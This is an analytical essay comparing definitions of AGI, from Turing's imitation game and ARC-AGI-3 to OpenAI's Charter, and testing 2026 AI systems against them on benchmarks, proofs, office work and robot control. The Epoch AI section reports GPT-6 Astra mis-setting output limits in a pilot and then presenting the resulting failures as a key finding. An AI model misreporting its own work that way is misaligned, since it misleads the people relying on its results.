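Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly until 2024, when the best competition entries passed 50%, partly by continuing to train on each puzzle during the test. Models that reason at length before answering then improved quickly on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used o3's score as evidence against AGI arriving very soon. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8% on the same test.

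Some of this progress probably came from practice. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that this has happened, deliberately or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the correct code for translating numbers into colours without being told it. In Chollet's terms, the model's experience had grown, so the same score was weaker evidence of intelligence.

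ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 short games, 110 of them private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and acts with a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the player's number, squared, so a system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Thinking between moves does not affect the score. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

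When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't imply that a typical person could finish them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the middle result among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't lower the standard.

### Standard and adapted setups

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on what a model retains between moves. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

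The dispute began in July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official setup had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported a much higher result when the reasoning was kept. ARC Prize replied that identical conditions make comparisons between companies fair, but it now reports both kinds of score.

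In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that comparing 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixes the two setups. The choice of setup can even change which level of reasoning effort scores higher. When ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels, it scored 35.2% at "none" and 17.5% at "low" in the standard setup, but 96.7% at "none" and 98.0% at "low" in the adapted one.

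The adapted setup seems closer to how people take the test, since they can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard setup is more like testing someone with severe amnesia and a notebook. It is useful for comparing models, but a low score on it may reflect poor note-taking more than slow learning.

In the adapted setup, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even successful AI systems to need far more exploration than people. By Wang's standard, though, actions are only one of the resources that matter. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

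### What the games test

ARC Prize says that its games isolate abstract reasoning. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University had written to help it. This is ARC Prize's best evidence that vision is not the obstacle, because the model must have perceived the grid well enough to play. But in another game the model scored 0% with and without the software, so the comparison doesn't rule out trouble with perception there.

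Perception mattered more in Melanie Mitchell and colleagues' 2025 study of similar puzzles. Models that received the grids as text sometimes matched people's accuracy, but their explanations often relied on superficial shortcuts instead of the intended idea. When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, although they still stated the right rule fairly often. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate or understate a model's grasp of an abstraction.

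The tests most clearly require rule induction, because the player has to infer an unstated rule from a few observations. Formal reasoning becomes useful afterwards. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a compact notation for positions and plans. One note recorded the turn and the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes similar behaviour in Claude Opus 5, which wrote its own equations for reflections. Neither model had to work this way, so formal methods seem to be a good way to adapt, even under definitions that never mention them.

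### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and it repeated the point after Astra's result. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike many human skills, such as nursing or running a business.

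The annual competition gives another reason not to treat high scores as proof of general intelligence. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, with a best score of 91.25%. Their programs run offline, and the teams knew the contest's format in advance. These scores don't show that the programs could learn nursing, for example, because a program can score highly without general intelligence.

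A test can be useful even if only failure is conclusive, though it is fair to complain that ARC Prize builds a harder one each time machines pass. If people can learn the games quickly and a machine can't, the machine doesn't meet the definition. If the machine can, testers have to look for other skills that it learns more slowly than people do. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. Researchers can check this now that machines do well on the puzzles.

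### How quickly people learn

One objection to all these definitions is that people learn slowly too. Children take years to learn to read, and students take years to learn to write proofs. This is a problem for a definition that requires fast learning in absolute terms, but not for ARC Prize's, which requires only human speed.

People also start with a great deal of knowledge. Chollet argues that inborn assumptions about objects, space and other agents are why people learn some things so efficiently. He therefore tries to give people and machines the same priors in his puzzles. The match can't be exact, because psychologists haven't settled which knowledge is inborn, and the adults who tested ARC-AGI-3 had years of experience with screens and probably with games.

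The *ARC-AGI-3* paper goes too far when it says that human reasoning, unlike that of AI models, doesn't depend on knowledge of a subject. People did far better at Wason's card task when it was about under-age drinking.

Over a lifetime, people still need far less data than language models. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments. The comparison is rough, since children also see, touch and move, and evolution shaped their brains beforehand. Chollet's treatment of priors complicates it further, because he subtracts inherited knowledge about the world but counts inherited learning strategies as part of intelligence. If the strategies people inherit count as part of their intelligence, the strategies a model acquired from trillions of words should presumably count as part of the model's.

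Whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person therefore depends on when one starts counting its experience. It does if the count starts at the first move of an unfamiliar game, at least in the adapted setup, but almost certainly not if the count starts at the beginning of its training. The count should start when a system begins a new job if the goal is to predict how well it will learn that job.

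## Definitions by task performance

Performance definitions classify a machine as AGI by the tasks it completes, regardless of how it learned to do them or what abilities it uses. The best-known definitions differ in which tasks count, whom the machine has to match, and whether it must also be cheap.

### Turing's imitation game

The oldest definition by task performance comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which describes a game where an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator makes mistakes as often as before. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.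 This is a low bar, because a machine could meet it and still be identified in seven games out of ten.

In Turing's imitation game, the players type their answers so that looks, voices and strength don't matter, and the machine's cost doesn't affect the result. Formal reasoning comes up only if the interrogator asks for it, and too much skill at it would be a handicap. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

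Turing also considered an objection from mathematical logic. Any machine that answers yes-or-no questions will get some wrong or never answer them, such as certain questions about what a closely related machine will do. He replied that nobody had proved people to be free of such limits, and that people also give plenty of wrong answers.

Cohen (2005) reports in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that critics have called the Turing test too behavioural, too dependent on language and too detached from the physical world. Turing himself conceded that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a human, so failure is weak evidence against intelligence. Some forecasting questions still use stricter versions of the test.

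### The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test. In a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of 22 jobs includes paralegal, computer programmer, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper, so the test covers physical work, but cost is not a criterion.

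MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks Nilsson's employment test as more demanding than making coffee in a stranger's house or earning a university degree as a robot student. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was too hard, and answered that humans do all of the jobs it lists. But no single human can do all of them, so a machine that could would have the combined skills of a whole workforce, which is far more than most people mean by "human-level".

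The fraction also depends on whether one counts workers or occupations. Retail salespeople far outnumber geographers, so a machine that could replace every retail salesperson would raise the fraction much more in a count of workers than in a count of occupations.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify whether the systems must outperform a typical worker or the best one. "Systems" is plural, so a collection of specialised machines might qualify. Unlike the definition of HLMI in expert surveys, the Charter's definition doesn't require the machines to be cheaper than people.

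The Charter also doesn't mention physical work. Morris and colleagues suggest that OpenAI didn't intend to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since companies close research teams for many reasons. Much paid work is physical, so excluding it makes the threshold of "most" work much easier to reach.

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) compared OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra with the Charter's definition of AGI. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided formally declaring that the company had achieved AGI. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman noted that AGI no longer has the contractual consequences it once had under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* list benchmark scores but do not estimate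 what share of the economy's work the model can do.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge a system by its capabilities, whatever process produces them.
2. Consider both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
4. Require only the potential to do the tasks, since laws or customs may prevent a capable system from being used.
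5. Test tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score.
6. Describe a path with several levels instead of a single finishing line.

The first principle matters most here, although Morris and colleagues accept that it could be revised, because research into the inner workings of models may one day make processes measurable.

Above its lowest level, "Levels of AGI" compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent system matches at least the 50th percentile of these adults, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. If a system were superhuman at 40 of 100 cognitive tasks, matched the median skilled adult at 15 and fell below it at 45, it would reach at least the Competent level on 55. That would make it a Competent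 AGI if "most" means more than half. Improving further on the 40 tasks wouldn't change its rating.

Morris and colleagues also use the scale to compare other definitions. They place the Charter's threshold at about the Exceptional level and those of several others, including Legg's early description of AGI, at Competent. Placing the Charter so high assumes a strict reading of "outperform humans", since a system that beat the typical worker would already be very valuable to employers.

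### Where formal reasoning counts

None of these definitions gives formal reasoning a weight of its own. It counts only through the tasks that need it.

| Definition | Human comparison | Physical work | Cost | Role of formal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | An ordinary person in conversation | Excluded | Ignored | Whatever the interrogator asks |
| Employment test | People who do each job | Included | Ignored | Jobs that need it, such as programming |
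| OpenAI Charter | People at work, level unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Its part in valuable work |
| Levels of AGI | Adults who have the skill | Not required | Ignored | Some of many cognitive tasks |

If one job in ten required proofs, a machine that could not write them could still pass nine tenths of the employment test. The ability to prove theorems would probably not be enough on its own for any job, because even professional mathematicians have to teach, review other people's papers and choose problems.

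Formal reasoning is still important. A bookkeeper makes few explicit deductions, but one who couldn't follow the rules of double entry couldn't do the job. An ability can be necessary for many jobs without being sufficient for any of them, and a score based on completed tasks doesn't show the difference. For example, OpenAI's launch figures for Astra include 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. Under a performance definition, the second figure is probably more informative.

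Some performance tests explicitly include formal work. Morris and colleagues describe five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. OpenAI's verification of its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean is an impressive example of the last task, but it is not evidence that an AI system can cook in any kitchen.

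### Block's table and Searle's room

The main philosophical objection to performance definitions is that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its behavior, so two machines could behave identically although only one is intelligent. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Whenever the interrogator types something, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

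Nobody could build Block's machine. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options. A short conversation of 1,000 characters could therefore proceed in about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible ways, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Doubling the length squares the number of sensible conversations.

Block answered that his argument is about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be conceivable. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence is only behaviour. It matters much less to someone asking whether a real machine qualifies as AGI, because a machine that fits in a building and talks sensibly for an hour must produce its replies by some compact method that works for sentences nobody wrote down in advance.

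A lookup table would have to be impractically large to pass an open-ended test, but a machine could pass a fixed benchmark of 1,320 tasks with 1,320 stored answers. Block's argument is therefore another reason to keep test questions private.

In his 1980 objection, Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to assemble replies that look like a native speaker's. Like a proof checker, the person applies rules without knowing what the symbols mean. Searle concluded that running a program can't by itself produce understanding, so following rules is not enough for a mind.

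The size argument doesn't help here, because the rulebook is a program and could be small. The usual reply is that understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rules and paper. Searle responded that the person could memorise the rules, do everything in their head, and still understand no Chinese. But it is hard to have reliable intuitions about such a person. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations for each word fragment, so someone doing one operation per second would take more than 6,000 years to produce one.

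Turing had anticipated this kind of objection. He pointed out that people can't observe one another's thoughts either, and normally assume by "polite convention" that everyone thinks. Examiners ask further questions to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learned it parrot-fashion. This supports treating behaviour as evidence of thought, but doesn't prove that thought consists only of behaviour. If Searle is right, a machine could do the tasks a performance definition requires without understanding anything.

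### Prices and intelligence

Aguilera Briones objects to definitions based on economic value because economic value is not a cognitive property. A machine can replace workers because it is cheap, and it can match people at things nobody pays for. Dishwashing is on Nilsson's list of jobs, and kitchens automated much of it decades ago with simple machines that spray hot water. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, argues that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of copying what people did, so human-level abilities may be a poor guide to a machine's usefulness.

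Prices also change, partly because of the machines themselves. In a hypothetical economy with only two kinds of work, $60 billion of translation and $40 billion of nursing, a system that outperforms people at translation alone does 60% of the valuable work, which is "most" of it. If competition between copies of the system then cuts the price of translation by 90%, translation is worth $6 billion out of $46 billion, or 13%, and the same system no longer meets the definition.

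An author can keep the target from moving by fixing the list of work at a particular date. Aguilera Briones mentions one such threshold, the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers automate them. But a definition with a fixed date gradually stops describing the current economy.

The best defence of economic definitions is that they track something society cares about. Governments planning for unemployment need to know which work machines can take over, and they can't learn this from a machine's score on a memory test. This is a sound reason to use economic definitions in labour policy, but a forecast about wages doesn't measure intelligence.

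### Scoring the definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones compared families of AGI definitions by how well they would let independent judges reach a public verdict, rating each family low, partial or high on five criteria.

| Family | Clear test | Breadth required | Position on autonomy | Comparison group | Stability over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
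| Economic value (the Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological test profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Definitions by task performance are weak because whoever claims that a system meets one can choose the tasks after seeing what the system is good at. OpenAI's Charter at least refers to the whole economy, but it doesn't specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, or how much supervision is allowed. Levels of AGI handles breadth and autonomy better, but it describes what a suitable benchmark would need without providing one.

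These ratings are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones asks others to repeat the scoring. Aguilera Briones also acknowledges doubts about using human tests on machines, which make the high clarity rating for psychological tests look generous. Someone who wanted a definition for forecasting would also weigh the criteria differently.

For each definition, Aguilera Briones recorded separately who writes it, who can revise it and who benefits from a verdict on whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI wrote the definition in its Charter and can change it internally. That definition is so loose that a company in OpenAI's position can tell investors that AGI has arrived and regulators that it hasn't without contradicting it.

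### How researchers measure performance

OpenAI's GDPval is the most direct attempt to test models on economically valuable office work. As Epoch AI explains, it covers 44 occupations, the best-paid, mainly digital ones in each of nine large sectors of the US economy. The 1,320 tasks require real work products, such as spreadsheets and presentations, and take a professional about seven hours on average. An expert compares the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks a winner or declares a tie.

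In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The top model in a later update reached about 74%. Patwardhan et al. (2026) found in *GDPval* that performance was improving roughly linearly. Newer scores are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, on a scale where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600. Under the usual formula for such ratings, Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's model. The scale includes no human professionals, so the rating doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would beat one.

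The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, produced very different results. It uses 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design that freelancers had already completed for pay, in about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Manus, the best agent when the index launched, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

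GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both concern paid work on a computer, and their launch figures are only a month apart. Much of the gap between them probably comes from the choice of projects, since those in the Remote Labor Index were longer and often involved video or three-dimensional models. Models have improved greatly since then, so the Index's 2.5% is only a starting point for comparison. But the gap shows how much a measure of "most economically valuable work" depends on whose work the testers collect.

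A task time horizon measures how long a task a system can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a range of software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to its success rate:

> P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human time, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours. If b is 1, a model with that horizon has an 80% chance of success on two-hour tasks and reaches 95% only on tasks of about 25 minutes, so the horizon doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with a day's work.

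The estimates have become very uncertain as models have approached the limits of the tests. In February 2026 the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. METR (2026), the research organisation that developed the measure, later tested GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that the result depended heavily on how it chose to treat the data. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report.

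### Tasks and jobs

A system with a high success rate on single tasks can still have a low success rate on a whole job. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks a week, and a system completes each one correctly 95% of the time. If its failures are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing all 20 correctly. To do so in 95% of weeks, it would need to succeed at each task about 99.7% of the time.

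Real failures are rarely independent. If the system always fails at the same kind of task, most weeks without such a task will go perfectly, and an employer can give those tasks to someone else. A system that checks its work and repairs half of its failures has an effective success rate of 97.5% per task, which raises the chance of a perfect week to 60%.

A similar gap appears in tests of longer work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 professional tasks in 55 sub-industries. The leading system, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a score of 77.4% but a pass rate of 45.9%, presumably because it often does much of a task correctly without finishing it to the required standard. Such work can be useful to a person who completes it, but it doesn't show that the system could replace that person.

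Jobs also include work that rarely appears on a list of tasks. A paralegal has to notice that a deadline has moved, remember which client dislikes telephone calls, and ask the right person when an instruction makes no sense. GDPval gives the model a clear assignment and the relevant files, so someone has already done part of the job. But people also make mistakes over 20 tasks, and most workplaces depend on colleagues to catch them. A fair test of whether a machine can do a job would give it and an experienced worker the same few months of work and the same colleagues to ask.

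## The AI systems of 2026 tested against the definitions

If skill at proof were sufficient for human-level general intelligence, a machine that proved hard theorems could also do an office job, count the mugs in a photograph and load a washing machine. Nobody could test this with the Logic Theorist, which could only attempt logic. The AI systems of 2026 can attempt all of these tasks, but they do much better at some than at others.

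### The proofs

When Tier 4 of FrontierMath launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Astra has also contributed to new mathematics. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years.

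In October OpenAI released proofs resolving many more open problems. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies limits on how closely an efficient program can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems.

The most famous result came on November 20, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628, an error of 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any x of one million or more stays below (√x × ln x) / (8π), which is about 550 when x is one million.

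### What people and proof checkers contributed

Alpöge played a large part in the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with a simpler setting and steered the work towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says Claude made an important suggestion near the end. The work took about six weeks. Maier writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was a library of roughly 17 million lines of Lean code.

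Lean's kernel could confirm that every step followed from the rules, but someone also had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's library of formal mathematics, already had a vetted version of the statement, and the theorem in the code matched it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative certified the statement and the proof the next day. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, and this shorter version has also passed independent checks.

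People don't always compare formal statements with the informal ones they represent. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Lean accepted both proofs, but Anthropic acknowledged that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the informal ones. OpenAI took more care over its proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes some of the basic physical forces. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the Lean version, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished.

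People also supply strategies. The physicist Nathaniel Craig had an idea for defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof work. Another physicist, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, used Astra to develop a quantum theory of gravity, which other researchers dispute. Lean could in principle confirm that the theory's equations follow from its assumptions, but not that the equations describe gravity correctly.

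A group of Fields medallists argued in September 2026 that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, which is understanding. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) similarly describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. A 17-million-line proof with no accompanying paper is an extreme case of a solution that people don't yet understand. This complaint is about what people gain from proofs. It gives a reason to doubt that proving theorems is all there is to mathematics, but no reason to doubt that the machines can prove them.

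### Which system did what

Several different systems produced these results, so the results don't show that any one system can do all of these things. AGI Society points out that an internal OpenAI model more capable than GPT-6 Astra generated the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra then formalised and verified. The internal model's proof therefore isn't evidence of what Astra can do. The October proofs also came from an unreleased model, and Alpöge worked with Claude.

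The same caution applies to versions of one model. Some of the tests below used GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. If the successor fails at a task, the earlier model would probably fail too, but if the successor succeeds, that is only weak evidence that the earlier model would.

GPT-6 Astra is extremely good at mathematics, even if we count only its own results, so it is a suitable test of whether mathematical skill comes with the other skills.

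### Research work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

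Epoch's researchers graded the models' work against the criteria they use for employees. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier criteria. The researchers would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

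While running a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The logic of this argument could still be valid, since failing to answer would have been evidence of weakness if the models had had enough room. Astra failed to check that premise, and proof doesn't train anyone to check premises, because in a proof they are given.

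Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported a later round with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models. None met the employee standard, although GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

These results are good evidence that the models can't yet replace Epoch's staff, but weaker evidence that they fall short of human level, because most adults couldn't plan an experiment on language models either. The results count against Astra under definitions that compare it with skilled workers, but hardly at all under those that compare it with a typical adult. The tasks also come from a single small employer whose work is unusual.

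### Elementary questions

A test of easy questions is more relevant to the typical adult. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people can answer without special knowledge. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign.

The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues sampled six answers to each question and calculated two main scores. The first is the chance that a single answer is right. The second is the chance that all 16 answers are right when a model answers each of the four questions in a family four times.

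| Model | One try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Misperceiving an image caused 73% of all wrong answers, usually because the model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had been changed.

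The second column looks worse than it is, because even with a small error rate, the chance of at least one mistake grows over 16 answers. If GPT-6 Astra's errors were random, a 96.8% success rate would give it only a 59% chance of getting all 16 right. Its actual score is much higher because its errors cluster on particular questions, and it answers most of the others correctly every time.

Four people answered one question from each family, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and got 90.8% right, which is lower than GPT-6 Astra's score on one try. The comparison is rough because of how Kelly and colleagues selected the questions. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, which tends to lower the models' scores, and then only families whose first question at least three of the four people had got right, which tends to raise the human score. They also didn't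 ask people the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure for consistency. Still, a definition that requires human-level performance can't reasonably require a perfect score on this test.

People and models were least accurate on different kinds of task. In the full set of 315 candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks, at 76%, and best on vision, at 84%. The models, which answered the smaller final set, did best on mathematical tasks, at 98%, and worst on vision, at 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to be less accurate where people were more accurate. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

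So deduction can't explain why people do well on the rest of the test, and it doesn't make models do well on it either. Models also showed consistent weaknesses in perception on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

### Controlling a humanoid robot

The one-year-old in Moravec's comparison is still ahead of AI systems in some respects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts and can keep the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten more attempts in rooms with different lighting, layout and details.

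GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. But in the models' 90 combined attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

The models had some ability to control the robot's movements. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt, and the abacus task requires precise hand movements. Laundry is harder partly because cloth changes shape when the robot touches it, so a plan made in advance is soon outdated. A person who had to load a washing machine by writing code for 29 joints might also fail. The test is therefore better evidence about whether these systems could take over physical jobs than about whether they are less intelligent than people, and it is irrelevant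 to definitions that leave out physical work.

### Whether skill at mathematics transfers

Someone who thinks formal reasoning is central to intelligence could acknowledge all these weaknesses but argue that they are temporary. Training on mathematics may teach a model to check its steps, try alternatives and detect contradictions, and these skills are useful for almost any task. On this view, a model's other abilities will improve as it gets better at mathematics.

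Some of the evidence supports this. Li and colleagues' model learned from syllogisms about abstract placeholders and became good at judging arguments about real things. Astra wrote out the rules of unfamiliar ARC games in logical notation. In the humanoid test, models used programming, another formal skill, to walk a robot across a room.

But the benefit seems to depend on whether the problem is already in words or symbols. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning raised its consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. A model that miscounts the objects in an image can reason correctly from that count and still get the answer wrong. The experiment varied how long the model reasoned, not how its developers trained it, so it is indirect evidence about transfer.

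The effect also looks modest in software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks Epoch's capabilities index down by subject. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Few kinds of practical work are closer to mathematics than programming, so strong transfer should have put Astra ahead there too. However, the gap is small, and the two companies trained their models differently in many other ways.

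A proper test would train two copies of one model, one on mathematics problems and one on something else, and then compare them on unrelated work. Even if the mathematics training helped a lot, formal reasoning wouldn't be sufficient for general intelligence. A model that could learn office work more easily because it had learned mathematics would still have to learn the office work.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas treats language as central to intelligence, as logicists treated logic. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task because predicting the next word requires extensive knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He argues that large language models, unlike people, have no clean separation between language and reasoning. His view explains the models' breadth better than a theory based on proof does, but it doesn't explain why a model that discusses coffee mugs fluently can miscount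 them.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman called the release the beginning of the AGI era and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A comment in *Nature* had argued in February 2026 that human-level intelligence was already here. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI even earlier: "We got AGI when we started to have language."

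AGI Society notes that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. Its own comparison had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for some tests, including the imitation game.

Gary Marcus responded to Huang by citing ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. Completing at least eight of them would be strong evidence that a system is general. Like the five tasks Marcus proposed in 2022, the list includes formalising proofs, which Astra does very well, and writing programs without bugs. A system whose only strength was formal reasoning might complete only those two. Other tasks include writing legal briefs without invented cases and screenplays good enough for an Oscar. Few people could complete eight of the tasks, so the test is harder than "human-level" suggests.

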